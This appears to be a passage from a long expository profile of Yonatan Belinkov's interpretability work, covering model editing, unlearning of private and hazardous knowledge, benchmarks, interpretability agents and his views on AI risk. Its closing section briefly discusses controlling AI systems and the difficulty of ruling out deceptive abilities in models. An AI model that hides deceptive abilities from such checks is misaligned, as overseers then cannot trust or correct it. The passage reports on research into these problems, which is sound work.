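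Meng and his co-authors presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale use. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, again including Belinkov and Bau, then developed MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). This method inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT had an overall score of 85.8. ROME, which has to make the edits one after another, scored 50.3 and had begun to deteriorate after 32 edits.

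### Does it help to know where a fact is?

The ROME paper presented successful edits as confirmation of its tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this connection fact by fact. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing it should work better at layers where its tracing effect is strong.

They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

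The first of these percentages is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and his co-authors tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures there, and there was little left for tracing to predict at the other layers. However, they got similar results when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

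The explanation from Hase and colleagues is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The ROME paper had similarly conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, but this explanation also covers layers outside the middle, because edits worked there too. On this account, tracing may still correctly show where information passes through the network, but that is a different question from where an edit works best. As Hase and colleagues acknowledge, tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. But a successful edit at a layer is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

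Meng and Bau discussed the methods and conclusions with Hase's team, who thank them in the paper. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of network, cites the team's finding as a further reason for testing edits layer by layer.

More recent results also suggest that tracing is an unreliable guide to the best layer to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports only a few examples, but in them tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing results across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between them was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. These figures compare layers rather than individual facts, so they do not contradict Hase's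 result, but they show that even the average pattern can differ between models.

### How well edits hold up

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and researchers have since tested editing on newer models under more realistic conditions.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly. The edited model answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. On the newer Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 98.7% under the usual test and 69.1% under the paper's realistic one.

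Two practices in the older tests account for most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct preceding words of the answer at each step, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The older test would have scored only the first two words. In a test on Llama 3 8B that changed only the cut-off, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

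Repeated editing gives worse results. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2% or less on all three models that Yang and colleagues tested, and the models got wrong nearly all the unrelated questions they had previously answered correctly. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, as its designers intended, but the best result for 1,000 edits was still below 30%.

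The damage depends on the model and the settings. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The usual measure of edit success stayed perfect throughout. In a milder case, MEMIT lowered the exam score only from 62.75% to 60.50%, but it also changed how the model weighed retrieved documents against its own memory, even on unedited facts.

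Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why a local change spreads. A layer's representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They define the relative size of an edit's effect in direction k as

R = √n × |c| ÷ σ

where c is the change in that direction, n is the number of sample inputs, and σ measures how strongly the representations normally vary there. If σ is tiny, even a small change is enormous by comparison, and later layers receive values unlike any they had in training. The formula does not prove that the model needs these weak directions for anything important, so the case against editing rests more on the experiments. In those, a simple system that looked up the new fact and added it to the prompt did better than every method that changed the weights, under all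 the conditions they tested. For keeping a model's knowledge up to date, looking facts up currently seems the safer choice.

### Which unit to change

The gender-bias study intervened on neurons and attention heads, while ROME intervened on a whole MLP layer at one token. Belinkov and Bau returned to the choice of what to intervene on in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey with eleven co-authors that was later published in *Computational Linguistics*. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* credits the 2020 gender-bias work with popularising causal methods in the field and sorts later research by the kind of mediator it uses.

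Smaller units give more precise explanations, but there are more of them to search. Researchers can test neurons one by one, but a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, far too many to try. A concept may also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons' values, rather than to a set of neurons. Such directions are often easier to interpret, but finding them requires an additional tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks representations down into simpler features). Researchers still have to test the direction with an intervention.

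The choice matters for predicting how a model will behave on new inputs. For instance, a model may refuse a request because it recognises it as toxic, or merely because the text mentions a particular demographic group. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but only the first mechanism is likely to work reliably on other inputs. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for new kinds of mediator that people can understand and that take little computation to find, including some more complex than a single direction. They also want standard evaluations, which are also an objective of Belinkov's Control-LM project.

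## What he says interpretability is for, and how he sees AI risk

By 2025 Belinkov was telling audiences that his field had to become more useful. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a short talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI dates to 30 November 2025, he said interpretability can be used to gain scientific insight, repair models efficiently and monitor new abilities as they emerge. Researchers have worked on interpretability for at least 40 years, but language models still make silly mistakes, such as stating that half a decade is 2.5 years, and people rely on them for complex work anyway. Most interpretability studies deal with simple tasks and small models, and each takes a lot of labour. He wants to scale up this work through automation (including AI agents that do the research), better algorithms and better evaluation.

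He made the same complaint in his university lectures. In the abstract for his 23 October lecture at NYU, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025), he says interpretability has fallen behind the way people use language models in practice. He is blunter in his abstract for Harvard SEAS, where he adds that the field has had little impact on the models' shortcomings.

In the FAR.AI talk he left monitoring to other speakers. For insight and repair he gave examples from his own group.

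### A bag of heuristics

Belinkov gives arithmetic as an example of insight. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models calculate with a general method, as children do when they add in columns, or recall sums from training data. Belinkov is the last author of the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2025.

The researchers first looked for the circuit, the small set of connected components that carries out the task. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, which represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and used arithmetic problems that it answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". As in the gender-bias study, they replaced one component's output with the value it had for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the model's answer shifted. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last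 position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

To check the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. Logits are the raw numbers that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the circuit accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on problems the model gets right.

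Within the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation. Many of them respond to a pattern that a person can recognise. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is strongly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68, which equals 158. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers, such as when the first is even. None of them singles out 158, but their many small contributions add up to make it the most likely answer. The authors call this a "bag of heuristics".

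An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. A 60% overlap between a neuron's activity and a rule was enough for a match, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the rules explain.

Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. Disabling neurons from several rules that apply to the same sum reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number from rules that don't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from its training, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage tested.

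The sums the model got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. The researchers had suspected instead that the model fails when too few rules apply to a sum.

In a 2023 interview for the Azrieli Foundation's magazine, Belinkov compared explaining a model to finding the few switches that determine its output. The arithmetic result fits this comparison only partly, since few neurons matter but no single one determines the answer. In the FAR.AI talk, he suggested that the bag of heuristics might describe language models more broadly, but this is still a conjecture. The study covered only sums of two numbers answered in one step, while current models often write out their working. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models that read numbers digit by digit may calculate differently.

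### Removing private data

Belinkov gave three examples of repairs in the talk. One concerned models that process both images and text but cannot count the legs of a zebra in a picture. His group found that different components handle images and text, and narrowed the gap in performance by intervening while the model runs. The other two examples were methods of unlearning, which change a trained model so that it no longer produces particular information.

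*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) deals with private data that models memorise during training. A model given the words "Contact David Lewis at" might complete them with his real email address. Removing the address from the training data and retraining the model is expensive, so REVS instead edits individual neurons in the MLP layers, where a neuron means the list of weights that determines what it adds to the representation.

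1. *Choose the targets.* Take the two rarest tokens in the address, because nobody can reconstruct the whole address without them. Then find neurons that are strongly active for the prompt and closely associated with one of these tokens.
2. *Project.* Calculate v = Un, where U is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final representation into logits. The result v has one number for each token in the vocabulary and shows which tokens the neuron promotes.
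3. *Demote.* Lower the unwanted token's number in v until the token falls to a chosen rank.
4. *Write back.* Calculate n\* = U⁺v, where U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square), and replace n with n\*.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. A removal score of 100 means at least one of the two tokens is no longer among the model's 100 most likely continuations. The next column shows how many other memorised items of the same kind the model still reproduced exactly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two measures. For the social security numbers, the mean also includes a further test with new prompts. The best competing method in each case was fine-tuning with limited weight changes.

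| Data | Removal | Other items kept | Overall, REVS | Overall, best rival | School maths test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 37.0 | 47.8 → 44.2 |
| Real email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 50.3 | 48.0 → 47.5 |
| Real web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9 | 44.3 | 28.0 | 48.0 → 47.8 |

REVS did best on the invented numbers, which the researchers had taught the model, and was less precise on real data. After it removed 50 web addresses, the model could no longer reproduce more than two thirds of the others. The model's general knowledge barely changed, but removing the numbers lowered its maths test score by 3.6 points, perhaps because the targets were themselves numbers. When the researchers tried to recover the deleted data from the model's internal states, REVS was the most resistant method or a close second. They have not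 yet tested it on larger amounts of data or in languages other than English.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is harder to remove than an address because it has no fixed wording. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which turn a representation h into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuild h from the list. Their training minimises

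‖ĥ − h‖² + λ × (sum of the features' values)

where ĥ is the rebuilt representation. The first part rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance between the two. Ideally each feature then corresponds to one concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

CRISP runs two sets of texts through the model, such as abstracts on expert-level virology and on general biology, and selects the features that are active more often and more strongly on the first set. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress those features on the first set, while keeping its representations of the general texts, and of some fluent sentences on related topics, close to the originals. This changes the model's weights. Some earlier methods suppress features only while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the model can skip that step.

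These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on biology, compared with those of two earlier unlearning methods. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests. On the first test, lower is better and guessing gives 25%.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency on related topics (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 |
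| ELM | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 |

CRISP removed more of the targeted knowledge than the other methods and did the least damage to the rest, but fluency on related topics still fell by more than a third. Some of the features it selected also covered unrelated topics. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, it selected a feature that a public database labels as being about flowers but that is also active on texts about viral replication.

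In his talk, Belinkov described the resulting model as less risky and still useful, which the table supports. However, a score close to guessing does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Ashuach and colleagues say traces may remain, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

### A common yardstick

One objective of Belinkov's ERC project is a standard benchmark. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), on which Belinkov is last author, provides one with two parts.

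One part compares methods for finding circuits. Each method has to propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. MIB measures the faithfulness f of each and calculates the area between the resulting curve and 1:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the circuit's share of the connections. A distance of 0 means that the circuits behave like the full model at every size. Random circuits scored about 0.7.

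The best method on average was a form of attribution patching introduced in a 2024 paper that Belinkov co-wrote. It estimates the effect of every connection at once instead of testing them one by one. On Llama 3.1 8B, its distance was 0.00 for arithmetic but 0.22 for the harder of two sets of school science questions, so it did worse on the more realistic task.

The other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a concept, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. It replaces the features the method proposes with their values from another question and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for answer position on the easier science questions, averaged over layers.

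| What the method uses | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this concept | 76 | 74 |
| Neurons | 63 | 69 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 55 |

Sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons, and here they were worse, which is awkward for CRISP because it depends on them. Belinkov said in his talk that he expects other ways of dividing up representations to work for unlearning too. The CRISP experiments do not show whether they would, because both methods compared with CRISP alter whole representations.

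MIB also tests whether models "carry the one" when they add two-digit numbers. With directions trained for this purpose, predictions were right 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama 3.1 and 35% in Gemma 2. Such low figures would be consistent with models adding by a bag of heuristics, although the method may have missed where the models carry the one.

### Agents as researchers

Belinkov ended his list of remedies by saying he hoped to have more to report on agents soon. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026), again with Belinkov as last author, describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent's task is to work out what each component of a given circuit does. It forms hypotheses, writes test sentences, runs interventions and revises its ideas, making about 14 tool calls per component.

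Human researchers had already explained the six circuits in the test. Another language model compared the agent's explanations with theirs, and the agent appeared competitive. However, a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results did about as well, and there were further reasons for doubt:

- Claude could recite one of the published circuits from memory, down to individual attention heads, and guess the general workings of others.
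- Some of the human explanations were questionable. Published work describes one head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts that token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

The researchers tested whether the agent relied on its experiments by mixing more and more noise into the results for the circuit Claude had memorised. The agent's performance fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it did rely on the experiments, but memory may have helped it when there was less noise.

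Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good explanation should group such heads together. For the memorised circuit, on a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. In four of the five circuits they tested this way, higher-scoring groups also tended to match the experts' more closely. They call the test a proof of concept.

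Agents could save a lot of labour, but researchers need a reliable way to check the agents' work. The narrowness that Belinkov complained about also persists. In November 2026, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* reported that most of the field's successful explanations still came from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

### What counts as useful

Belinkov's collaborators Hadas Orgad and Tal Haklay took up the same theme in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), a position paper that he did not co-write. They and their co-authors call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions that serve some purpose outside interpretability. They judge it by how precisely it specifies an action and how good the evidence is that the action helps. CRISP is one of their examples of work that does well on both.

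Belinkov closed his talk with a call for new algorithms, tools and language, while Orgad and colleagues argue that the field lacks criteria for success more than it lacks methods. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. REVS meets this standard because it was compared with fine-tuning, its closest rival. MIB only ranks interpretability methods against one another, but Orgad and colleagues still welcome it as better than no comparison.

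They also discuss an objection from David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Belinkov's own example of insight, the arithmetic study, is research of this kind. It repaired nothing, and its authors suspect that better arithmetic will require changes to training or network design rather than interventions after training.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman has a different objection. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, she argues that a checklist is too vague and that researchers should define each task as a decision problem. In her example, an auditor has to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments, using explanations from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers must specify the possible facts, the auditor's options, what the auditor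 sees, how they will score the decision, and how the facts and observations are related. They can then calculate

value of information = best expected score with what the auditor sees − best expected score from base rates alone

Suppose half of all models had toxic training data and a perfect reasoner could identify them 55% of the time. That is only 5 points better than guessing, so a disappointing result would be little evidence about the quality of the explanations. Better explanations cannot raise this limit, because they only help people use information that is already there. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) distinguish this limit from how much explanations could add to people's existing judgement and how much they improve people's decisions in practice.

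How results are scored also matters for unlearning. The CRISP paper's overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for ordinary knowledge of the subject, general knowledge, fluency, staying on topic and removal of the hazardous knowledge. On cybersecurity, the untreated Gemma 2 2B scored 52.57, higher than the CRISP version's 49.02. A developer who relied on this score alone would leave the hazardous knowledge in place, but one who cared mainly about misuse would remove it.

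### Alignment, control and risk

Belinkov has said little in public about the dangers of AI. When the Technion announced his Open Philanthropy grant in January 2023, it quoted him as expecting the research to help with unexpected behaviour in AI systems, "including potentially harmful behavior". The university added, without attributing the view to him, that AI's objectives should match humanity's interests even if its abilities eventually surpass ours.

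In the 2023 interview with the Azrieli Foundation, he said he had given alignment a low priority for much of his career because the threat "seemed so far-fetched and so remote". He had recently begun to think that maybe scientists and legislators should take the problem more seriously. He wanted AI systems to be unbiased and to do what people want. He also wanted people to think about "longer-term risks", though the article does not quote him on what these are. The article cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI will cause a catastrophe within a century.

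According to the Technion, he said at a conference in May 2025 that if people do not understand how AI systems work, "we won't be able to control them later". He gave modest examples from image generation, where targeted updates make pictures more relevant and diverse or remove particular styles.

Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026) also gives control as a goal of his research, along with making models more robust, efficient and reliable. In it, he asks how to delete information about himself that he doesn't want ChatGPT to have, and how to delete instructions for building a bomb. A news search found no later statement from him on the probability or timing of an AI catastrophe, or on which regulations he would support.

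His claim that control depends on understanding goes further than the evidence. Developers already influence models through fine-tuning and the choice of training data, usually without knowing the mechanisms, and Hase's team found that researchers can edit a fact in a model without first locating it. The claim is more convincing for checking models. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly rule out deceptive abilities in a model without understanding how it makes decisions. They also acknowledge that proving the absence of dangerous mechanisms is still largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.
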